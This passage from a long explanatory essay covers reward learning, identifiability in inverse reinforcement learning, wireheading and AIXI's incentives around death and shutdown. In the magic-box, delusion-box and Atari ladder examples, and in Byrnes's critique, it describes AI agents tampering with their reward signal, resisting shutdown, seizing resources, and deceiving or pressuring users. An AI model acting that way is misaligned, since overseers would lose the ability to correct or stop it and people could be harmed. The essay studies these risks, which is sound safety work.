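Always going left still earns 1 per step, for a return of 10. Always going right earns 9, then 8, then nothing, for a return of 9 + 0.9 × 8 = 16.2, as before. If the left cell had a potential of 3 instead of 0, both returns would fall by 3, to 7 and 13.2, and going right would still be better by 6.2. Yet someone who read the shaped rewards would conclude that the robot likes walking right and gets nothing from the right-hand wall, even though the wall is its only reason to go right under the original rewards.

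Engineers use shaping to speed up learning, since a robot rewarded for progress doesn't have to find the far wall by chance. The penalties for going back are essential. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which a program learning to steer a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving. In the shaped corridor, the penalty cancels the reward, so a trip from the left cell to the middle and back earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

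Adding the same constant to every reward is also harmless if the task never ends. With γ = 0.9, an extra 1 per step raises every policy's return by 10. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that this holds only if the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts. The robot in the maze could, so subtracting 1 per step gave it a reason to hurry. For a similar reason, the potential of any state that ends an episode has to be 0. Otherwise the leftover term would favour some endings over others.

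### What different kinds of evidence leave open

How much an observer can learn about an agent's reward function depends on what they observe. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out, for many kinds of data, which changes to the reward function would leave the data exactly the same. They assume unlimited data and an observer who knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. They consider the remaining ambiguity harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same answer to the observer's question.

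An observer learns least about the reward function from an agent that always acts optimally. Skalse and colleagues assume that such an agent takes every optimal action some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse. For a robot that always goes right, this rules out the all-zero reward but leaves every reward function that makes the same actions best in each state, so rewards of 2 and 200 are both still possible.

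An observer can learn more about the reward function from an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational agent usually picks the best action, and it picks a worse one less often the more return it would lose. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage (its expected return minus that of the best action) and β sets how reliable the agent is. In the left cell of the corridor, going right has a return of 16.2. Pushing the left wall once and then going right has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 16.2 = 15.58. With β = 1, this gap of 0.62 means that the robot steps right 65% of the time. If the reward at the right wall were 3 instead of 2, the gap would be 1.43 and the robot would step right 81% of the time. An observer who knows β can therefore use how often the robot steps right to tell whether that reward is 2 or 3.

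This observer can't detect shaping, which changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount and so leaves the advantages unchanged. Economists had already found this in their models of repeated choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to a 2002 proof by Magnac and Thesmar. If the observer doesn't know β, doubling all the rewards and halving β also gives the same choices.

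Many systems instead learn rewards by showing a person two clips of behaviour and asking which is better. If the person makes Boltzmann-style mistakes and the clips can be of any length, these comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. This can be proved by comparing a single step with an empty clip, whose return is 0. With β = 1, a person who picks the step 73% of the time must assign it a reward of 1, and one who picks it 88% of the time a reward of 2.

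A person who never made mistakes would give the observer less information, because their choices would show only how they rank the clips. Knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C doesn't tell the observer whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C, and the best policy can depend on that when the environment involves chance.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
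|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any that keep the same actions best in every state | Yes |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping; moving reward between chance outcomes of an action without changing the average | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials for all starting states; any change to unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Any change to impossible steps | Yes |
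| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Rescaling; any change to impossible steps; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero | Not always |

### When the environment changes

The reassuring answers in the last column apply only while the environment stays the same. The can-collecting robot shows why. As before, nine in ten searches on a low battery succeed and earn 2, while the rest end in a rescue and earn −3, for an average of 1.5. A rival reward function that assigns 1 to a successful search and +6 to a rescue has the same average, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. The robot can't choose which outcome it gets, so the two reward functions lead to identical behaviour.

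Then the battery ages, and a low charge lasts through a search only half the time. Under the owner's reward, searching on a low battery is now worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 on average, so the robot should recharge instead. Under the rival reward, the same search is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5, so a robot that had learned that reward would keep running its battery flat.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any average reward. The result covers all data that depend on the reward only through each action's expected return, including data from optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

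The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the outcome of a step. A designer can exclude the rescue-loving rival by requiring that reward depend only on the state and the action, but shaped rewards can then produce the wrong behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose an observer learns the shaped rewards for the corridor and records them by cell and action, with a reward of 9 for stepping right in the left cell. Someone then closes a door between the left cell and the middle one. A robot that uses the learned table will bump into the door forever, for a return of 90. Under the original rewards, bumping into the door earns nothing, and the robot should turn round and push the left wall.

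Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, conclude that using a learned reward in a new setting requires a further rule for choosing among the policies that the candidate rewards recommend. The alternative is to gather more varied data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that balance reward against randomness in their choices. They show that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching such an agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

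The corridor shows why a second discount factor helps. At γ = 0.5, staying on the left is better under the original rewards, by 2 to 1. Under the shaped rewards, calculated for γ = 0.9, going right is better, by 9 + 0.5 × 8 = 13 to 2. The two tables now predict different behaviour, so the observer can reject one of them. The observer may not need to recover the reward fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that data from environments with linearly independent transition probabilities are enough for a learned reward to carry over to new environments.

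### When the agent may be irrational

So far the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions, but nobody knows exactly how people do this. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split the explanation of a policy into two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

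Several pairs explain why the corridor robot always goes right:

- A rational planner maximises return, and the walls pay 1 and 2.
- An anti-rational planner minimises return, and the walls pay −1 and −2. Going right scores −16.2 and going left −10, so this planner goes right.
- An indifferent planner goes right whatever the rewards are, and they are all 0.
- A greedy planner looks only one step ahead, and each step to the right pays 1.

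An indifferent planner is compatible with any reward function, so the policy alone gives no information about R. An assistant trying to serve the person could not tell from the policy which reward function to pursue. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function that fits the evidence is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

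Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem. The anti-rational planner with reversed rewards makes the same choices as the rational one in every possible corridor, because minimising the reversed reward is the same as maximising the original.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data, doesn't settle which planner-reward pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A few extra symbols, which apply the planner to the reward, turn any such program into one for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent pair is just the policy plus a short instruction to ignore the rewards, and the greedy pair is nearly as short, so both are about as simple as an explanation can get. Reversing the signs of both the planner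 and the reward also adds only a few symbols, so simplicity can't separate a person's real goals from their exact opposite.

The remaining step, that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it but offer it as a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person can change their mind. The policy doesn't contain any of this information. Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could get around the problem by inventing a language in which the intended pair is a single symbol, but they would have to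 know that pair already. The conjecture is also of limited importance, because the sign reversal would defeat a preference for simplicity even if the reasonable pair were the simplest of all.

### Assumptions about the planner

People constantly infer one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. They call these normative assumptions and compare the situation to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case cannot imply what ought to be. An observer who adds such assumptions can make progress in inferring goals. Researchers have built models with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the biases and the preferences together. Another method starts with an almost rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person's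 systematic errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider it very hard in practice to derive the missing assumptions from evolution, even though many biases could turn out to be efficient ways of using a limited brain in the environments of human ancestors. They also object that human goals are not the goals of evolution.

Another possible way to identify an agent's goal is to look at its internal calculations. In their example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She might want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to please Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is better. The calculations differ even though the action is the same, so someone who could read them might be able to tell which goal she has. They would still need to know what the symbols in the calculations refer to, which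 is hard to work out in a human brain.

The choice of assumptions affects how an assistant treats people. If an assistant used drugs or propaganda to make someone behave differently, two accounts would fit everything the person did afterwards. Either their goals are unchanged and the intervention has overridden their judgement, or they are rational and always had a goal that called for the new behaviour in the new circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann calculate that an assistant may choose to intervene even if it thinks the second account very unlikely, provided it can instil a goal that is easy enough to satisfy.

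*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims that, outside very narrow domains, researchers will never completely eliminate the ambiguity about which reward function explains a person's behaviour, or the errors in their models of how people choose. The practical question is then how much harm a small modelling error does.

### Mistaking means for ends

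Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them for their health. An assistant that wrongly concludes the person likes vegetables will cook more of them, when the person would have loved a healthier ice cream. In reinforcement learning terms, the assistant has confused reward, which a state provides now, with value, which includes the rewards that the state leads to.

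Marklund and colleagues show how harmful this can be with a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. There it can stay, or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The aim is to maximise the average reward per step.

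Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves completes a cycle in 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. Its average reward is (100 − 1)/102 ≈ 0.97, the best possible. Suppose a learned reward function is correct except that it assigns 5 to the instrumental state instead of −1. Under this function, always moving earns (100 + 5)/102 ≈ 1.03 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5, so the agent stays there forever. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst that any policy can get.

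Potential-based shaping also rewards progress towards a goal, but it doesn't do this damage because it subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves when it adds the potential of the state the agent enters. If the agent stays put, the two cancel at each step, apart from the discount. Here nothing is subtracted, so the agent collects the bonus for being near the goal again and again.

Learning from comparisons can produce this error by itself. The usual method assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards in it. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider how promising the situation is when the clip ends. They prove that if the clips are single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the example, with the common state at 0, the learned reward is about 99 for the terminal goal and about 97 for the instrumental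 state, whose true reward is −1. The theorem that comparisons determine the reward exactly does not apply here, because it assumes that people judge clips only by their rewards.

Something similar happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It kept receiving reward on the rung, while completing the level would have ended the game. Marklund and colleagues expect this kind of failure wherever the states that matter most are hard to revisit and the promising states before them are easy to remain in. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, because a cured patient would stop coming. However, their theorems about severe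 misalignment cover only the three-state example, and the evidence from more complex environments is limited to a few cases like the ladder.

Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a remedy that scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and learns both the reward and value functions from people's choices. This replaces one assumption about the human planner with a more plausible one, but works only as well as the new assumption fits. Marklund and colleagues suspect that perfectly separating ends from means may be too difficult. In their example, even a learned reward that is 97% true reward and 3% value gives 1.94 per step for staying in the instrumental state and 1.00 for moving on.

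## A box that displays the reward: what in the world the agent is maximising

An outside observer has to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The agent receives a reward at every step, but it still has to work out what in the world the reward depends on. Its experience may fit several answers that call for very different actions.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne built their 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, around an example of this, which Cohen and Hutter retold for general readers in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always correct, so what follows isn't due to a badly chosen measure. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives the program's reading as its reward.

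Once the agent has a long record of rewards, two hypotheses explain all of it. The reward could be the number the box displays (the box hypothesis) or the number the camera records (the camera hypothesis). Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent than the camera is. The reward could also be something further along the chain from box to agent, such as the signal in the wire or the contents of a memory cell. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the agent can't tell from past rewards which hypothesis is right.

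The agent's plan would depend on which hypothesis it believed. If it were sure of the box hypothesis, it would try to improve the world, since nothing else raises the number on the box. If it were sure of the camera hypothesis, it could get a reward of 1 by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

### Six assumptions

Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and defended it in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. It concerns agents much more capable than people, which plan over long periods in a world they have to learn about. It rests on six assumptions:

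1. The agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of finding things out, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It doesn't start with so strong a bias towards the box hypothesis that it dismisses the camera hypothesis untested.
4. Testing the difference is possible and cheap.
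5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent wherever winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead to an experiment. Suppose the box reads 0.6 and the agent holds a card reading 1 in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera hypothesis predicts 1.

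Whether this test is worth running depends on the probability of each hypothesis and on how many future rewards count. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely, the box will stay at 0.6, and the agent loses 0.1 in reward by neglecting its work during the test. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can get 1 instead of 0.6 at every later step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 200. In Cohen's example of a pointless test, the odds are a billion to one and only five rewards matter. The expected gain is then about two billionths, which is less than the 0.1 lost, so the agent should skip the test.

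If the agent runs the test, its reward will be 1, because the machinery passes on whatever the camera reads. That reward contradicts the box hypothesis, so the agent drops the hypothesis and plans to maximise the camera's reading.

A card in front of a camera does no harm by itself, but people would take it away or switch the agent off, and the agent would lose reward. The last two assumptions imply that a sufficiently capable agent could find a way to stop them and would win the contest. It would also have a use for any leftover resources, because cutting the risk of ever losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million would raise its expected reward, even if that meant building defences against comets. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would end up competing with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, and would lose.

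An interviewer suggested that the agent might find it easier to overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen replied that this would leave the agent just as exposed, because someone could still shut the computer down the next day. Cohen doesn't expect a merely human-level agent to behave like this, because an attempt that fell short of taking over would get the agent switched off, making it a poor way to earn reward.

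The argument also applies without a magic box. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent receives reward when its camera detects a human smile, and it glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens.

Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after a 1950s experiment in which rats neglected to eat so that they could keep activating a wire to their brains' pleasure centres. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other kinds of reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but captures the designer's aim badly. The program that rode its bicycle in circles needed a better reward function, but that wouldn't help with the camera, since the box is already perfect. The remedy there has to keep the agent from controlling the signal.

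### Which assumptions critics deny

Cohen says the third assumption fails for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than the hypothesis that there is a planet with a computer on it, and that reward comes from a memory cell in the computer that records who won. The agent would reasonably ignore the second hypothesis, and could hardly test it by moving pawns. An agent that does economically useful work already has to know about computers and cameras, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

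The operators might try to train the camera hypothesis away by occasionally covering the lens and pressing a button that tells the agent to disregard the reward. Cohen replies that the agent could still hold a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Enough complications of this kind might eventually make the camera hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like someone to investigate whether they would.

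Designers can also deliberately make other assumptions false. Cohen has described an agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome among the models it finds plausible. Such an agent avoids anything new, including the experiment with the card, so the second assumption fails. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may decide that the experiment would sacrifice too much reward, in which case the fourth fails. Cohen considers it less promising to have other AI systems guard the camera. If they maximise reward too, the agent can offer to secure their reward along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse.

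Alex Turner rejects an earlier step in the argument. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and denies that trained agents will generally aim for reward. A robot that earned reward for putting rubbish in a bin may come to care about rubbish in bins. It could understand what its reward button does and still have no reason to press it. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill everyone and wirehead forever, but doesn't think AIXI is the limit of any real training process.

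Cohen treats this as a denial of the first assumption, since an agent that isn't pursuing reward doesn't need theories about where reward comes from. He replies with a thought experiment in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent has to use the score to find out what counts as success in each game. So it must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it could tamper with any observation. The argument is convincing for the games, but it is less clear that an agent that uses reward as evidence there would pursue reward everywhere else. Cohen expects that it would because the strategy works.

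Turner and Cohen agree more about what the agent would do than about why. Turner's essay includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values.

Experiments can partly answer whether trained networks care about the reward signal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that received a signal when their needs were relieved, and that could relieve them without doing the task. The signal's total was provably capped, and solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting checked. Yet in both of the paper's tasks, agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task undone. A modest penalty for resetting the signal was enough to get them working on the task again.

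These agents didn't reason their way to the signal as Cohen's agent does, and they earned less than they could have, so the result gives little support to the six assumptions. It also doesn't refute Turner, who expects an agent that happens to press its reward button early in training to press it more often afterwards. Turner advises designers to keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects.

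In the essay, Cohen assigns odds to the assumptions that deliberately favour the optimists. Cohen gives a 25% chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35% of the very advanced agents that incautious developers would run, and a 10% chance that every one of those agents violates some assumption. After making generous allowances for laws and other ways of preventing such agents, Cohen puts the chance of survival at 61% at most. These odds are personal judgements, and someone who agrees with Turner about the first assumption would choose very different odds.

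### The delusion box

Eleven years before the camera example, Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion about reward maximisers with a shorter argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agents are modelled on AIXI, and the environment consists of an inner environment and a "delusion box". The inner environment produces observations, which pass through the delusion box before reaching the agent. At every step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program to the delusion box. The program can turn any observation into any other, but initially it leaves them all unchanged.

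Ring and Orseau consider four agents, which differ only in what they value and when:

| Agent | What it values | Which future steps count | Uses the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, from 0 to 1, in its latest observation | A fixed number of coming steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a set goal, which can happen only once | All, but each step of delay halves the value | Yes |
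| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | A fixed number of coming steps, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Having ruled out as many possible environments as it can | One step, a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 forever. The agent may not be certain that the box exists, so let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward the agent could get without using it. Trying the box has an expected reward of at least P. Leaving it alone has an expected reward of at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, assuming the agent gets the maximum reward of 1 if there is no box. Trying is better when P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, the agent will try the box when it is more than about 71% sure that the box exists.

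The goal-seeking agent needs less evidence that the box exists before using it, because it values reaching its goal sooner. Suppose reaching the goal would take ten steps, and displaying a fake sequence of observations that meets it would take only two. Each step halves the value, so the fake is worth 2⁸ = 256 times as much as actually reaching the goal. The agent will use the box if the chance that it exists is greater than 1 in 256.

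The prediction-seeking agent can make mistakes when predicting the real world, so it does better to program the box to show the same thing at every step, which it can predict perfectly. A constant display gives the knowledge-seeking agent no information about the inner environment, so this agent has to observe that environment to rule out more possibilities. Ring and Orseau's argument covers the ideal version of the knowledge-seeking agent, which already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

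The reward-seeking agent changes only one part of its observation, so it can still see everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who keeps the ability to reason. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which leaves them blind. In the camera example, the agent is dangerous because it can still see while wireheading, and so can notice someone coming to remove the card.

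In Ring and Orseau's model, the reward-seeking agent values the number in its observation by definition, so it never has to choose between a box hypothesis and a camera hypothesis. A software demonstration called *AIXIjs* (2017) implements the same idea in a grid world. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward reads about 10¹⁶, which is more than it could ever earn without tampering. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review arguments that agents like AIXI would seek unlimited power in order to intervene in their own reward. Cohen's later argument adds a reason why an agent that was initially uncertain about the source of its reward would do the same.

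Ring and Orseau suggest that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But it would clear an office of cans only when doing so gave it information. Other researchers have looked for a way to give an agent an ordinary goal and still stop it from using the delusion box.

### Utility functions over a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from the fact that people care about things they can't see. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, presumably resting in the kitchen, and Hibbard judges them to be reasonably happy. That judgement rests on a mental model of the dogs, which past observations helped to build. An artificial agent could do the same in two steps. First it learns a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. Then it scores the states that the model considers likely:

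u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Here z is a possible sequence of hidden states of the world, and the sum runs over all such sequences. In the camera example, suppose the utility is the number on the box. An agent that covers the lens with a card knows it has done so, and according to its model the box still reads 0.6. The card therefore doesn't increase the agent's utility, and it makes the box harder to keep track of.

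Hibbard gives an example with three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third, which copies the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, but it doesn't, because that would make its guesses less reliable. If it keeps watching, it always guesses correctly. The copied variable departs from its usual pattern 1% of the time, so after one missed observation the guess is only 99% reliable, and after a long enough gap it is little better than chance.

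The protection comes from the agent's need for information. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would lose nothing if it stopped observing. His argument also rests on examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents.

The harder problem is getting the goal into the model. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so it can only be a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", for the agent to match later to something in its learned model. The description may match nothing in the model, or more than one thing. For instance, if the description is a set of pictures of the number on the box, it would also match the digits in the camera's image.

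Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) allows for a designer who can't settle on one description. The agent has a set of candidate utility functions, each of which scores the whole history of its interactions, and it weights each one by its probability given the evidence:

Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

This lets the agent learn what to value, but uncertainty alone doesn't stop it from covering the camera. Suppose two candidates are equally probable, the number on the box and the number the camera sees. If the box shows 0.6, covering the lens with a 1 scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, while leaving it uncovered scores 0.6. The designer has to give the camera candidate a very low probability from the start, but Cohen's third assumption is that an advanced agent is unlikely to have such a strong bias.

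Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward signal as evidence about the right utility function and constrain the agent's actions. Roughly, the agent may take an action only if the rewards it expects to receive agree with those implied by its beliefs about the utility function. If it believes that the number on the box is what counts, covering the camera with a card that produces a reward of 1 while the box reads 0.6 fails this test, so the designer doesn't have to list that action as forbidden. But the constraint depends on the quality of those beliefs, so the designer still has to supply sensible candidates for the utility function.

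### When the model's concepts change

A goal that refers to parts of a model can become undefined when the agent replaces the model. Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as real. If the utility function assigns scores to the old model's states, and the new model has different states, the agent has no scores to plan with. De Blanc suggests finding the correspondence under which the two models behave as similarly as possible, and using it to carry the old scores over.

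Suppose the agent's first model of the magic box has a single variable, "the number". Later the agent learns that a circuit inside the box stores the number and a panel on the front displays it. The circuit and the panel have always agreed, so the old variable corresponds equally well to both. If the agent applies its scores to the panel, it can get the maximum score of 1 by rewiring the lights. The agent now faces the same choice between the circuit and the panel that it faced between the box and the camera.

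Hibbard accepts that the match between a goal and the model may change as the agent learns, and suggests that people's goals work the same way. For people this is mostly harmless. Someone who learns that the body is made of cells doesn't stop caring about their mother. But this may not be true of other agents, and de Blanc's method guarantees only that the old and new models behave alike, so the designer might not approve of the result.

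### Rewards from measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that the box should measure consequences in the world. They call such rewards "grounded", and they object to training AI systems on the judgements of people who rate an answer without seeing how it turns out. The reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one learning Spanish. The user's reported satisfaction then adjusts how the system combines the measurements. If an agent were making too many paperclips, people could show concern, and the reward would change before the factory had used up the planet's resources.

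This deals with a weakness of human ratings, since advice that merely sounds good won't lower anyone's heart rate. But the agent gets the heart rate through a sensor and a data link, which can go wrong in the same way as the camera. Similarly, a step counter strapped to a dog would record exercise that the user never did.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected soon afterwards that the proposal does not solve the alignment problem. An agent that is good at getting reward could deceive or pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. It would also have a reason to prevent any change to the reward function that would make its current plans score worse. Silver and Sutton rely on people to correct a bad reward by trial and error, which is possible only while the agent is unable to stop them.

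## An agent whose future can end: horizons, discounting and death

Whether an agent has a reason to stop people from switching it off depends on how its rewards while running compare with what it gets afterwards. Suppose a robot earns 0.1 for every step it keeps running, and it can press a button that shuts it down for good. With γ = 0.9, running forever has a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Shutting down has a return of 0, so the robot should keep running. If we subtract 0.2 from every reward, running forever earns −0.1 per step, for a return of −1, so the robot should press the button.

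Without a button, the subtraction would lower every return by 2 and change no choice. With the button, a robot that runs for n steps loses 2 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 0 if it shuts down at once and nearly 2 if it runs for a long time. The designer could restore the original ranking by also subtracting 0.2 for every step after the shutdown. Being off would then have a return of −2, which is worse than running at −1. But designers rarely specify a reward for the steps after the end, so it defaults to 0. Whether that makes the end attractive depends on the rewards before it.

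### How the default affects training

Simulators for robots that walk or balance usually end an episode when the robot falls, which speeds up learning. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns against combining this practice with negative rewards, because falling quickly then becomes a good strategy. The usual remedies are a penalty for falling or an "alive bonus" for every step before the episode ends.

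Programs that learn by imitation have the same problem. In one common method, a second network estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert, and the learner's reward rises with D. If the reward is the logarithm of D, it is never positive, so the learner tends to end the episode early. If the reward is always positive, the learner has an incentive to delay the end, even when the task is to reach a goal and stop. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) traces both biases to the implicit reward of 0 for the final state. One remedy is to learn a reward for that state too.

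Either bias can look like skill on a task that suits it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, therefore includes two tasks that reward opposite behaviour. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always ends the episode early does well on the second and badly on the first.

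Rewards learned from people's comparisons are vulnerable too. If both clips in a comparison have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so the constant can't be inferred from the person's answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that whether ending an episode is desirable can depend on this arbitrary constant. Its remedy is to add imaginary steps with a reward of 0 after the end, which gives the learned rewards a fixed point of comparison.

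### Death in AIXI

AIXI's formula has no off switch, but AIXI has a similar default. Its candidate environments are programs, and some programs stop producing output, for example because they get stuck in a loop. No algorithm can identify all of these in advance, so the mixture has to include them. Suppose such an environment gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other percept 0.3. The remaining 0.1 corresponds to no percept. A set of probabilities like this, which may add up to less than 1, is a semimeasure.

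Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies. A policy chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so the agent stops acting if no percept arrives. This definition assumes a single stream of percepts, so it doesn't cover the deletion of one copy among several. Under a second definition, a dead agent enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept forever. They prove that every policy has the same value under both definitions if the death state has a reward of 0. AIXI therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although its formula doesn't explicitly assign one.

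Their next two theorems concern an agent that knows its environment exactly and has at least one available action with a value other than 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. The same shift would make no difference under ordinary probabilities, which add up to 1.

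The agent in the camera example had rewards between 0 and 1, so it had a reason to resist being switched off. If someone subtracted 1 from all its rewards, the most it could get by tampering would be 0 at every step. If it treated being switched off as death in Martin and colleagues' sense, that would also give it 0 at every step.

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using negative rewards to make an agent suicidal, as a safety device. Other proposals for a "tripwire" shut an AI down when it violates some condition, which a sufficiently intelligent agent may find a way around. A suicidal agent wouldn't need such a condition, because it would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it had improved itself into a superintelligence. Martin and colleagues admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to self-destruct would be hard.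 It might, for instance, threaten people to make them shut it down.

### What survival teaches

AIXI itself doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience. Suppose it starts by considering two environments equally likely. Both produce the same percepts, but the risky one has a 10% chance of stopping at each step and the safe one never stops. The chance of surviving ten steps is about 35% in the risky environment and 100% in the safe one. After surviving ten steps, AIXI lowers its probability of being in the risky environment from 50% to 26%, and its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step from 5% to 2.6%. After fifty steps, that estimate is about 0.05%.

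Martin and colleagues prove that this happens generally. The longer AIXI survives, the more weight it gives to the safe version of its environment relative to the risky one, and its estimate of the risk along the path it follows tends to 0, whatever the true risk is. This is because only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

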